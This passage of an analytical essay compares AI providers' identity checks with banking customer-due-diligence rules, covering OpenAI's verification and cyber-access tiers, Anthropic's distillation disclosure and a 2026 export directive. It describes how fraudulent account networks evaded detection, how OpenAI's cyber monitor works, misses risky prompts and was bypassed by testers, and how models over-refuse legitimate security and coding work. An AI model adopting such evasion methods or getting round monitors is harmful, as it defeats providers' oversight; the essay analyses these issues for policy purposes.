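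Under the rule, a company needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that they will go into a data centre that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of "total processing performance", an official measure of chip speed. That is roughly 750 to 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, depending on the version. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence.

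A data centre in Malaysia that wants American chips now has a strong reason to find out who ultimately owns its larger customers. The 2024 proposal began as a response to hackers renting small servers without being identified, and the data centre has no new reason to identify them.

### Google DeepMind's proposal to vet the users of models

In April 2025 Google DeepMind applied the comparison with banks to people who use finished models. Its paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* covers several defences against misuse, including security, monitoring and access restrictions. For access restrictions, it uses banks' customer checks as a template for vetting users before they can reach dangerous capabilities.

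This puts the check at a different point from both earlier proposals. A biologist who wanted a model's help with her emails would not need vetting, but she might if she wanted detailed help with a dangerous virus. How much computing she used, or whether she was foreign, would matter much less. But the paper sets out an approach to research and safety, and does not describe checks that Google's customers had to pass.

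### OpenAI's organisation verification

OpenAI introduced an identity check in the same month. It presented the new status, "Verified Organization", as a way for developers to unlock its most advanced models. *OpenAI Non-Announcement*, a thread on the company's developer forum, describes how the check worked for some of the first people to try it. An administrator went to the organisation's settings, where the site asked for a payment method, and then moved on to Persona, a separate identity verification company, to photograph a government identity document and take a selfie for comparison.

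An old account with a good payment record did not count as verified. A developer could have opened one in 2021, paid every bill and built a business on GPT-4 without showing a passport. The trigger for an ID check was an access upgrade, when the developer wanted a particular model or feature.

How much a customer had spent still affected when OpenAI required verification. OpenAI sorts API customers into five usage tiers, mainly by how much they have paid so far. When it released o3 and o4-mini, two models that reason in steps before answering, a forum user reported that customers in tiers 1 to 3 could not use them without verification. Customers in tiers 4 and 5 could use them, but needed verification for some features, such as a running summary of the model's reasoning. Within days OpenAI also required verification for a new image model.

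So a customer who had spent more faced a lighter requirement, whereas in banking a larger sum triggers a check. Banks check large sums because the money itself may be criminal, while OpenAI treated past payments as evidence that a customer was a real business. Somebody who wants to misuse a model for a week is unlikely to build up a long payment history first, although a well-funded group could do so fairly easily.

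OpenAI said at the time that a small minority of developers deliberately broke its usage policies, and that it wanted to reduce unsafe use while keeping its advanced models available to everyone else. This doesn't fully explain why its biggest customers still had to verify before they could see summaries of a model's reasoning. OpenAI may also have wanted to hinder distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, because a competitor can learn a lot from a model's reasoning.

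### Developers' objections

Many people in the forum thread were angry. They did not want to give a photograph of their face and identity document to Persona, a company they had never chosen to deal with, and they feared that it would pass the data on or that hackers would steal it. Others were willing to do the check but could not complete it. Links expired before people could use them, and the site kept producing the same dead link. One developer failed because the photograph of a driving licence was blurry, and then couldn't start again. Another had already bought credit to try o3 and o4-mini.

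A developer trying to start a business alone complained that OpenAI could lock small customers out at any time, and that they had no contact at the company who could help. The developer planned to have alternatives ready, even if that took extra time and effort. A check that works badly can therefore drive away honest customers and still let through someone with a convincing forged licence and a good camera.

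One user argued that the check broke an Oregon law against "swiping" driving licences, which means running them through a device that reads the barcode or magnetic strip. The argument against the check itself looks weak. Photographing a licence may not count as swiping, and the law, as the user quoted it, lets a business swipe a licence to verify the identity of somebody who pays by a method other than cash. But it also forbids the business to store or share the information afterwards, so the user's worry about what happens to the data is better founded.

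People who post in such a thread mostly have a grievance, so the thread can't show how many developers minded the check or failed it. It does suggest that OpenAI gave customers little warning before the check began to block their work.

### From one organisation every 90 days to one organisation

At first, one identity document could verify only one organisation every 90 days. A consultant who managed systems for five clients and used her own passport to verify them all would have had to wait 360 days after the first to verify the fifth. The limit also slowed anyone who wanted to use one passport to verify a series of invented organisations, but it did not stop them.

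OpenAI has since tightened the limit and widened the check. Its help page *API Organization Verification*, as of November 2026, says that a person can verify only one account or organisation, and that OpenAI may block access after further attempts. Taken literally, an employee who verified one company with her passport could not verify her next employer. The consultant would need someone at each client to complete the verification.

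In the wider check, OpenAI may ask to verify the business, a person's identity, or both, depending on the product. For a business, it can require the legal name, address, registration or tax number, information about the company's activities or intended use of OpenAI, and proof that the applicant is authorized to act for it. OpenAI may compare these with official records and screen the business for risk. An advertiser needs only the business check.

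This fixes a weakness of the 2025 version, in which one employee's driving licence could be enough to verify a company of any size, even though the licence doesn't show that the company exists. The help page still doesn't list the owners' names among the things to prepare, so a real company with a hidden owner might pass. A bank would have to look for that owner under the second CDD measure.

Approval for one product does not necessarily carry over to another, and some programmes, such as Trusted Access for Cyber, which OpenAI introduced in 2026, have their own requirements. A customer may therefore have to pass several checks on one account, whereas a bank can usually rely on its first check until it has reason to doubt it.

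Customers who fail the ID check keep the access they already have. OpenAI does not manually override results or give details of its decisions, and it allows retries or appeals only in some cases. A bank would have to end the relationship with a customer who failed its checks. OpenAI's milder consequence makes sense for a developer who submits a blurry photograph and would otherwise lose a working product, but less so for someone who submits a forged passport. Under the help page's terms, that person is also denied only the upgrade, unless OpenAI acts against the account for some other reason.

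## 2026: AI checks prompted by suspicious use and linked accounts

OpenAI's 2025 check applied when a developer wanted to use a particular model or feature. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also began asking people for identification because of how they were using their accounts. That year, Anthropic described misuse that is hard to detect by looking at one account at a time.

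### Anthropic's disclosure about distillation

On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies of distillation, which means training their own models on Claude's answers. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), the companies generated over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

| Company | Exchanges | What it was after, according to Anthropic |
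|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, the grading of answers, and harmless versions of politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Coding, data analysis, computer vision and the use of software tools |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and the use of software tools |

Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, so the three companies went through resellers with large networks of accounts. One network had more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It mixed the distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers, which made the distillation harder to spot. When Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

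Many of the requests would have looked ordinary on their own. In a typical one, the user asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning fully, as a student or an office worker might. Anthropic became suspicious when hundreds of accounts sent variations of the same request tens of thousands of times. It linked the accounts to the three companies through IP addresses and request metadata, and in some cases other companies had seen the same activity on their platforms. The DeepSeek accounts also shared payment methods and sent their requests in coordinated patterns.

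Anthropic then tightened verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-up organisations, which fraudsters had exploited most, but did not say what the stricter checks involve. Programmes like these often offer cheaper or easier access to people who say they belong to a certain group, so they probably attract people willing to lie about it.

None of the three companies responded to requests for comment, according to a news item on the website of MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange. The Chinese government did respond to a later accusation that Moonshot had distilled American models to build Kimi K3, released in July 2026. According to *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, published by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the ministry rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that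 distillation was common in both countries.

Anthropic reported these figures itself, and it has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*, reported that many people online had little sympathy because Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had allegedly downloaded from pirate libraries. This may make the complaint hypocritical, but it does not affect whether the accounts were fraudulent.

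### Counting linked accounts together

The average number of exchanges per account was surprisingly low:

16,000,000 ÷ 24,000 ≈ 667

Suppose a provider checks the identity of anyone whose account passes 10,000 exchanges. The average account in this case would have reached less than 7 per cent of that threshold. The 24,000 accounts could have made 240 million exchanges between them, 15 times as many as Anthropic reported, without triggering a check.

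If the provider could tell that the accounts were linked, it could add them together, as a bank does with linked transactions. About 15 average accounts would then be enough to pass the limit:

15 × 667 = 10,005

The average can hide large differences between the companies, though. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts for its 3.4 million exchanges. If it used 500, Moonshot would have averaged 6,800 exchanges per account, while the other two companies would have averaged about 560. If it used only 300, its average would have been about 11,300, above the limit. A limit on each account might therefore have caught many of Moonshot's accounts and hardly any of the other two companies' accounts.

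AI providers can recognise links between customers more easily than exchange bureaus can, because they can compare what customers write. Two accounts with different invented names and payment cards may still send nearly identical requests at the same times of day.

But honest customers can also look linked. If a lecturer gives 60 students the same exercise, they may all send similar requests from the university's network on the same evening. At 200 exchanges each over a term, they would together pass the 10,000 limit. A high total doesn't show that anyone has done anything wrong, since a shop's customer service chatbot could easily reach 10,000 exchanges in a week. It would be reasonable to ask who is behind the accounts and what they are for once they reach the limit, but the total would be a poor reason to close them.

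If a provider closes all 20,000 accounts in a reseller's network, it also cuts off unrelated customers whose requests were mixed in, some of whom may not know that their supplier was using fraudulent accounts. Some of the accounts were on other companies' cloud platforms, where Anthropic may see less of the activity. Anthropic has begun sharing technical indicators with other AI companies and cloud providers, which could help connect accounts that no single company would recognise as linked.

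### Trusted Access for Cyber

On 5 February 2026, OpenAI introduced an identity check based on how customers use their accounts, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that can write and run software. It was the first model OpenAI treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. OpenAI did not have definite proof that the model reached this level, but could not rule it out.

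Hacking and defending against hackers involve much of the same work. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks the model to find vulnerabilities in some code, and who may want either to fix them or to break in. OpenAI therefore let everyone who logged in use the model, monitored what they did with it, and later asked some of them for identification.

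OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a document about the model's abilities and safeguards, describes the process, which works roughly like this:

1. A fast classifier decides whether a conversation is about cybersecurity at all.
2. If it is, a slower model sorts the content into categories. "High-risk dual-use" content, such as scanning large numbers of systems for weaknesses, could serve either attack or defence. Harmful content includes such things as working malware and the theft of passwords.
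3. OpenAI may block the content or send the request to a model that is less capable of hacking. It also keeps a record of risky activity on the account.
4. A user who frequently does high-risk dual-use work must verify their identity through Trusted Access for Cyber to keep the advanced capabilities.
5. If OpenAI sees signs of malicious intent or increasingly harmful use, it can warn the user, restrict the account, or suspend or ban it.

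The less capable model was GPT-5.2 at launch. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), users who thought the system had misclassified their requests could report the mistake or apply for trusted access.

The identity check falls most heavily on the professionals the programme is meant to help. A penetration tester, whom companies hire to attack their systems and report the weaknesses, may trigger it within days because nearly all of her work looks like hacking, while a web developer who asks about one security flaw will probably never have to show a passport. OpenAI launched the programme on the same day as the model because it knew the monitoring would flag some valuable work.

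OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* sets separate rules for customers who build their own products on its models through the API. OpenAI may temporarily cut off a customer's access to a model if suspicious activity passes certain thresholds. If the customer attaches a separate code to each end user's requests, OpenAI may cut off only the user concerned, after human review and warnings. Otherwise the whole organisation may lose access. The suspension ends after seven days, but a customer who thinks it is a mistake can ask support to restore access sooner.

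Suppose a company sells a coding assistant to 5,000 programmers, and one of them uses it to attack a hospital. Without the codes, all 5,000 programmers' requests appear to come from one customer, and the other 4,999 may lose the assistant too. The provider has to separate people who share an account, which is the opposite of the problem it has with distillation.

### Daybreak Blue and Red

OpenAI has since added more levels of access. In April 2026 it announced a version of GPT-5.4 for vetted users, GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses fewer security requests. In May it launched Daybreak, a cybersecurity programme that CyberScoop reported had three levels of model access. In August it reorganised trusted access into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

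OpenAI described the options as follows at the end of November.

| | Standard access | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can have it | Ordinary customers | Approved adults and organisations | Approved businesses, with a few individual exceptions |
| Intended work | Secure programming and code review | Malware analysis, responding to attacks, testing fixes | Advanced security tests and research into vulnerabilities |
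| Fewer refusals | No | On some models, such as GPT-6 Sol | Also on stronger models, such as GPT-6.2 Astra |
| Specialised cybersecurity models | No | No | Yes, but the newest requires separate approval |

Applicants may have to describe their organisation, its security skills and the work they want to do. Buying a large contract does not guarantee approval. Approved users must not resell their access or build it into products for customers. After approval, the extra access stays off until an administrator enables it, and in some of OpenAI's software the user must also switch it on.

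The tiers differ greatly for the most sensitive work. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports an internal test using advanced requests, such as requests for ways to bypass a login or gain extra privileges on a computer. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent of them with standard access and 2.0 per cent with Blue. The specialised GPT-5.6-Cyber, available through Red, completed 95.0 per cent.

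An individual who passed the Blue checks no longer faced OpenAI's automatic blocks around GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model still refused nearly all of these requests. Those refusals seem sensible, since a passport shows who someone is but not whether a company has given them permission to attack its network.

### False positives

OpenAI tested the slower model in its monitoring system on a deliberately difficult set of examples. Of the user prompts that the model flagged, 37.1 per cent were high-risk or harmful. The other 62.9 per cent were false positives, meaning harmless requests flagged as risky. When the model checked the coding model's responses, only 24.1 per cent of its flags were correct.

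These figures do not measure how often OpenAI flags ordinary customers by mistake, because the test contained borderline cases and examples that had fooled an earlier version. OpenAI accepted more false positives to catch as many dangerous requests as possible. Even so, the monitor missed about 22 per cent of the risky prompts in the test. UK government testers also found a general way to get round it after about ten hours of work.

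Users have reported false positives in work that had little to do with security. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026), a guide for programmers, describes dozens of reports from Codex users. One user was reorganising his own program's interface, and another was preparing an entry for a machine learning competition. OpenAI staff thanked the first user and said his report would help them tune the classifier. In the forum post *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, a user complained of being warned after building a simple tool for editing web pages. These reports come from the users themselves, and people who were rightly flagged have little reason to post about it.

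Security professionals have complained too. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many of them were getting high refusal rates from OpenAI's and other leading AI models.

According to OpenAI, a high volume of potentially risky requests can also lead to extra checks on everything a user asks certain models, including questions unrelated to cybersecurity or biology. The checks are temporary, but new risky activity can extend them. A security researcher who uses one account for work and personal tasks might therefore have to wait longer for help with a birthday speech because of her work requests.

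### Checking approved users again

People who have passed the checks for individual Daybreak access can lose that access if they stop meeting OpenAI's security requirements, and must then verify their identity again. OpenAI now requires them to log in with a hardware security key, a small physical device that is much harder to steal remotely than a password. It announced this requirement for 1 September 2026 but later gave existing users until 1 October.

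The user's passport is still valid, but OpenAI can now be less confident that the verified person is using the account. The florist's bank had the same problem when large foreign payments arrived in her account. The hardware key makes it less likely that someone else is using the account, although a user can still lend out both the account and the key.

Some approved users had to verify again because of OpenAI's mistake. OpenAI found a technical problem in its verification process, withdrew Daybreak Blue from the affected accounts and emailed their users to ask them to reapply. It apologised, but would assess them under its current requirements and did not guarantee they would regain access. In Recommendation 10's terms, OpenAI had reason to doubt the adequacy of its earlier checks. Checking again was the right response, but it burdened people who had already done what OpenAI asked.

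An applicant who fails may not learn why, as with OpenAI's organisation verification. This makes it harder for a fraudster to improve a forged document, but also for an honest applicant to correct a mistake.

### Identity checks on Claude

Anthropic began asking some Claude users for identification in April 2026. The user photographs a physical passport, driving licence or national identity card and may have to take a live selfie. Persona, which OpenAI also uses, carries out the check and holds the images. Anthropic can look at them when it needs to, for example to review an appeal, and says it does not train its models on them.

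The help page Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* gives three broad occasions for a check:

- when a user wants certain capabilities;
- as part of routine "platform integrity" checks;
- as part of other safety and compliance measures.

The first is an access upgrade, and the other two are vague enough to cover almost anything. In April, a spokesperson said more specifically that the checks applied to a small number of cases where activity suggested fraud or abuse (Business Today, 2026).

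In June Anthropic published a new privacy policy, which took effect on 8 July. It covers the collection of identity documents, selfies and facial geometry templates (measurements of a face that software can compare with a photograph). SC Media's *Anthropic updates privacy policy to require government ID for some users* (2026) reports that, according to company spokesperson Michael Aciman, the change affected a small subset of users whose accounts Anthropic had flagged but not banned, and would let them appeal instead of losing their accounts outright.

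If it works this way, the check is an improvement for someone whom a classifier has flagged by mistake. But a document can settle only some doubts. It can help a 30-year-old whom Anthropic has mistaken for a child, or a real customer whose account looks like one of thousands of fakes. It is much less useful to someone whom Anthropic suspects of writing malware, because people who write malware can also have valid passports.

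A user who passes the check can still lose the account. In June, Anthropic's help page listed reasons it might ban someone after verification, including being under 18 or having created the account in an unsupported location. An identity document can reveal a user's age and may suggest where they created the account, so users who submit one to keep their accounts may give Anthropic a reason to close them. By August, Anthropic had shortened the list and added checks on organisations, which must give their legal name, address and registration number.

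### Age prediction

OpenAI also asks some users for proof of age based on what it infers about them. In January 2026 it began introducing age prediction in ChatGPT. The system estimates whether a user is under 18 from signals such as their stated age, how long the account has existed and what times of day they use it. If it concludes that the user is probably a minor, ChatGPT applies stricter limits on sensitive content. An adult misjudged as a minor can remove the limits by verifying their age through Persona with a selfie or an identity document.

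A user does not have to do anything wrong to trigger this. A 40-year-old teacher who mostly asks about school subjects in the afternoon could look rather like one of her pupils. Even a small error rate would affect a lot of people: if the system misjudged 1 per cent of 500 million adults, five million of them would have to prove their age or accept the limits. (Both figures are only an illustration.)

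Anthropic does not allow anyone under 18 to use Claude, so its response to a suspected minor is harsher than OpenAI's. According to Gizmodo, Anthropic announced in December 2025 that it would flag users it suspected of being under 18 and deactivate their accounts. An adult mistakenly flagged as a minor would lose access to Claude entirely, while on ChatGPT she would still have a restricted version.

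An age check can also require less information than a bank's CDD. The provider only needs to know whether the user is over 18, and a selfie may be enough to show that, without a name or address. If the user sends a passport instead, the company that checks it gets far more information than it needs.

### How these checks differ from the banking rule on suspicion

A flag from a classifier is weaker than suspicion in the banking sense. OpenAI tells users that a safety notice does not by itself mean they have broken its rules. A flag is most like an alert from a bank's transaction monitoring, which staff investigate before deciding whether they suspect anyone. An AI provider that asked for a passport after every flag would be acting on much less evidence than a bank that checks a customer on suspicion.

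Identification also has a different effect at OpenAI than at a bank. A bank that suspects a customer of laundering money must report him even if his passport is genuine. OpenAI has no general duty to report suspicions to an agency like FinCEN, and a flagged user can regain capabilities by verifying their identity. OpenAI continues to monitor verified users and can withdraw trusted access if they frequently make harmful requests. Verification still makes abuse riskier for users, because someone who has shown a passport may find it harder to return under another name after a ban.

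Banks also must not tip off a customer they have reported. AI providers have no such general rule. One OpenAI notice to GPT-5.5 users, which the company reproduced, began, "This chat was flagged for possible cybersecurity risk." It suggested rephrasing the request if this seemed wrong, and linked to Trusted Access for Cyber. An honest programmer needs this information, but a hacker also learns that the chat was flagged and for what kind of risk, and can try again with different wording.

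OpenAI was less open at first. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a user quoted a notice, apparently from OpenAI, about plans to notify people when it sent their requests to a weaker model. Without those notifications, a programmer might have thought the new model was bad at the job. By June, OpenAI was telling Codex users about extra safety checks and letting them decide whether to retry with a weaker model.

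Users still want to know more. *Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, another forum post, complains that a warning did not identify the prompt that caused it or the rule that prompt had supposedly broken, so the user could not tell what to avoid. More specific warnings from OpenAI would help this user, but they would also help someone testing how much they could get away with.

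As in banking, a request for identification is weaker evidence of suspicion if people also get such requests for ordinary reasons. OpenAI's 2025 check applied to whole groups of customers, so nobody could conclude from it that they were under suspicion. Claude users who are asked for identification cannot be sure they are under suspicion either, because the help page allows for routine checks, but Anthropic's statements to the press make suspicion seem the more likely explanation.

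Secrecy matters more when a provider wants to find out who is behind a group of accounts. Anthropic detected MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, it saw MiniMax redirect nearly half of its traffic to that model within 24 hours. If Anthropic had asked for a passport as soon as each account looked suspicious, the people running the accounts would probably have moved to new ones, and Anthropic would have learned less about the campaign. But MiniMax could keep collecting Claude's answers while Anthropic watched.

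## June to December 2026: AI providers without the identity data they needed

The checks that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced in early 2026 mostly applied to accounts that had attracted attention. In June, the US government gave Anthropic an order concerning its two newest models. To comply without cutting off every customer, Anthropic needed to know the nationality of everyone who used them. It did not, so it switched the models off for all its customers. A few months later, some people who had shown Anthropic a passport lost their accounts.

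### The directive of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which shared the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, for defensive cybersecurity.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the export control directive arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. It suspended access to both models by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, but Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, a technique for getting round a model's safeguards.

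US export controls also apply inside the country, where giving controlled technology to a foreign national counts as a "deemed export". *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, describes the directive as the first known use of these powers to restrict a particular frontier model.

Anthropic had only hours to respond. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) ran a script that greeted Fable 5 about once a minute. The script got its last reply at 9:58 pm and an error message at 9:59 pm, four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived. Anthropic's other models, such as Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

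### Why Anthropic could not apply the order selectively

On 12 June, Anthropic said only that it was disabling the models for everyone to ensure compliance. On 30 June, it explained more fully in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that the order took effect immediately and the company had "no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time".

The Next Web's *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models* puts more emphasis on the technology, arguing that selective enforcement was impractical on a cloud service shared by many customers. This is less convincing, because Anthropic routinely bans individual accounts, and two weeks later it restored Mythos 5 to some organisations but not others. It could block accounts selectively but didn't know which ones to block.

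The contact, payment and connection details in an ordinary account give some indication of where a person is. If Anthropic had blocked everyone outside the United States, it would have cut off an American on holiday in Spain, whom the order allowed to use the models. It would also have kept serving a Spanish student in Boston, even though the order did not allow that student to use them.

Identity documents would have been of limited help in identifying foreign nationals. Few Claude users had gone through Anthropic's ID check, and it accepted driving licences. Gizmodo's *Anthropic's New ID Checks for Claude Won't Save Fable 5* notes that licences in most American states do not show citizenship and that foreigners on visas can get them. A foreign passport is also inconclusive, because its holder may be an American citizen too. Anthropic did not explain whether the order counted permanent residents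 as foreign nationals. If the order did not count them, a check would also have had to accept residence cards.

Business customers were harder still. Suppose an American insurer has built Fable 5 into its claims software, and 200 of its 3,000 employees are foreign nationals. All the employees' requests reach Anthropic through one API key. US employers have to check that new staff may work in the country, so the insurer knows who the 200 are, but Anthropic does not. Greenberg Traurig warned that companies might have to control such indirect use too, including requests from autonomous agents. If the insurer's agent sends a request on its own, somebody has to decide whose nationality counts.

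Anthropic could have switched the models off for everyone and then let people back in as they proved that they were American. This would have been slow. Anthropic said the directive affected a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. If 200 million of them had applied, and Anthropic could have checked a million a day (both figures are only an illustration), the last would have waited:

200,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 200 days

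In the event, the general suspension lasted less than three weeks.

### How access returned

Mythos 5 was the first model to return. On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore it to a set of US organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called these organisations "certain trusted partners". This was much easier to carry out than the original order because Anthropic already knew who its Mythos customers were, the government had approved them as organisations, and nobody had to sort millions of accounts by nationality.

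The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 became available worldwide the next day. Paying customers on most plans could use it for up to half of their weekly limit until 7 July, after which they had to buy credits to use it.

The terms had little to do with identity, and none of the following commitments is a customer check. Anthropic said the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also flags harmless programming requests more often. According to DW, a German broadcaster, Lutnick lifted the restrictions after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier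 access to some new models, share information about serious jailbreaks, put staff and computing power into joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard.

A nationality check would have been a poor remedy for a jailbreak anyway, because an American criminal could have used the technique as easily as a foreign one. Anthropic also reported that much weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, so a foreign hacker could have switched to one of those.

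### Accurate records that lacked the necessary information

In Recommendation 10's terms, Anthropic's records had become inadequate, although nobody had shown them to be false. If a student in Ohio had signed up under her own name and paid with her own card, her file was as accurate on 13 June as on 11 June. But a new rule made her nationality matter, and the file had never contained it.

The closest banking equivalent is the rule for existing customers, under which banks update old files according to materiality and risk. Suppose a country bars foreign nationals from keeping more than EUR 100,000 in its banks. A bank with two million customers has passport copies for most of them, but 300,000 old files contain only a name and a signature. The bank can check which of those 300,000 customers have balances above EUR 100,000, perhaps 4,000 of them, and write to them first.

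Anthropic could not narrow the task in this way because the directive had no threshold. A single question to Fable 5 from one foreign national would have violated it, so a customer who used the model once a month mattered as much as one who used it all day.

Banks also usually get much more time. American banks had about two years to prepare for FinCEN's 2016 rule on beneficial owners. With a month's notice, Anthropic could have asked everyone who wanted to keep Fable 5 for proof of citizenship and kept serving those who provided it. Many Americans without passports would still have lost access, but far fewer Americans would have lost it than did on 12 June.

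A business can comply with a sudden order if the order depends on information the business already has. Banks sometimes have to act within hours when a government sanctions someone. They can do so because the sanctions list gives names, and often dates of birth, which banks have already collected from their customers and verified.

### Whether to collect nationality in advance

After June, an AI provider could reasonably consider asking every customer for proof of nationality in case of another such order. Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to assess whether they need controls based on users' nationality. A provider that already had the data could have kept serving its verified American customers on 12 June, and hospitals or software companies that depended on the model would have had less disruption.

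But the provider would have to guess which facts the next rule will depend on. The June directive depended on nationality. The export rule that took effect in November depends on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, and Anthropic's own restrictions depend partly on where a user is. Age matters as well. A provider that wanted to be ready for any rule would have to hold more information about each customer than most banks do, and most of it would never have a legitimate use. The information would also go out of date as people moved, changed jobs and became citizens.

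The privacy case against collecting the data is strong. A passport scan is useful to identity thieves, and a leaked list of users by nationality could endanger dissidents or refugees. European data protection law requires companies to limit the personal data they collect to what they need for a specified purpose, and preparing for an order that nobody has issued seems unlikely to qualify. Storing the documents with a specialist company moves the risk to that company. Persona checks identities for Anthropic, OpenAI, Reddit, LinkedIn and others, so a leak there could affect customers of them all. Gizmodo reports that Discord, a chat service, dropped a plan to use Persona for age checks after researchers found that Persona had been comparing users' biometric data with government watchlists. Anthropic says its contract limits Persona to verifying identities and improving its ability to prevent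 fraud.

Collecting users' nationalities could also make orders based on nationality more likely. In June, the government could not shut out foreign users without shutting out American businesses too, which probably gave it a reason to settle the matter quickly. If Anthropic had been able to cut off only foreigners, the restriction might have lasted much longer, because the people affected would have had little influence in Washington.

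The drawbacks of collecting everyone's nationality in advance therefore seem to outweigh the benefits. A provider could get some of the benefit by preparing a procedure instead. It could decide which documents to accept, test the check on volunteers, and plan to record only that a customer had passed. A provider with such a procedure would still have needed more than one evening to check millions of people, but its American customers might have begun to return within days.

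### Suspensions after users showed Russian passports

In October 2026 Anthropic faced complaints from people who had given it more information. The first complaints came from Russia. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) reported that users there had begun losing their accounts on 1 October, and that Anthropic's letters mentioned suspicious signals. One user had paid $200 a month for more than a year. Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia, so the published rules are enough to explain the blocks.

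The complaints at the end of the month are harder to explain. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) describes a Russian citizen living on a four-year visa in New Zealand, where Claude is available. He used Claude for work and personal projects. Anthropic asked him to verify his identity, and suspended his account without explanation as soon as he uploaded his Russian passport. It had charged him for his subscription two days earlier. People with Russian documents in Georgia and Armenia reported similar problems. Another user appealed unsuccessfully and could only export his old chats.

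Anthropic had not commented on the complaints, and its list of supported regions contains nothing about citizenship. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) noted that no independently verified evidence showed that nationality alone had caused the suspensions.

Several other explanations are possible. One user in Georgia published a letter, apparently from Anthropic, saying that its automated systems had detected many signs of rule-breaking and that staff had confirmed them. If Anthropic asked for identification because an account already looked suspicious, those earlier signs could explain the ban. A Russian passport might also have strengthened a suspicion that someone had opened the account in Russia. Some users with Chinese passports passed the check even though China is also unsupported, which is evidence against a blanket ban on passports from unsupported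 countries. Still, several people reported losing access immediately after the upload, so the document probably played some part. Users with Russian passports who passed would have had little reason to post about it.

A user's employer can also matter. Anthropic's rules exclude companies registered in unsupported countries, their employees anywhere in the world, and companies controlled by people or organisations from those countries. If the man in New Zealand worked remotely for a Moscow company, he would be barred whatever passport he held. In November, Russian media reported the rule on employees as a new ban, but Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a 'new' Claude AI ban* (2026) found the May and November versions of the supported-regions list identical and traced the rule to the previous year.

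If Anthropic did treat the passports as proof that these users were in Russia, it made the mistake of inferring location from nationality. It had avoided the opposite mistake in June, when it refused to infer nationality from location. A passport is weak evidence of where its holder lives, especially when so many people have left the country that issued it. Monzo had a similar gap when it accepted only UK residents but stopped checking addresses. A New Zealand visa, a tenancy agreement or a local driving licence would have been much better evidence of residence, and a bank would normally have asked for something similar.

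### Government measures and the events that trigger them

The June directive did not require Anthropic to check its customers, but no company could have restricted only some users under it without doing so. The trigger was a person's use of either model, so Anthropic would have needed to establish each user's nationality before their first request. Other US measures of the period have quite different triggers.

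| Measure | Event that creates a duty or commitment | Customer check |
|---|---|---|
| Directive of 12 June, lifted on 30 June | A foreign national's access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5 | None stated, but necessary for selective compliance |
| Executive order of 2 June | A developer's plan to release a model | None reported |
| White House accord of 29 September | Training or deploying a frontier model | None reported |
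| Export rule on rented chips, from 19 November | Export of advanced chips to certain data centres | The exporter has a reason to find out who owns the data centre's customers |

The executive order concerns government testing of AI models before their public release. *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026) describes the order's plan for a framework under which developers would give the government access for up to 30 days before release. The White House discussed a framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others on 4 August but would not publish it (Forlini, 2026), so outsiders cannot tell whether it mentions customers. The government's known dealings with companies that summer were also mostly about releases. It worked with OpenAI before the launch of GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google gave it early access to a cybersecurity model.

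The accord of 29 September is a voluntary agreement signed by President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

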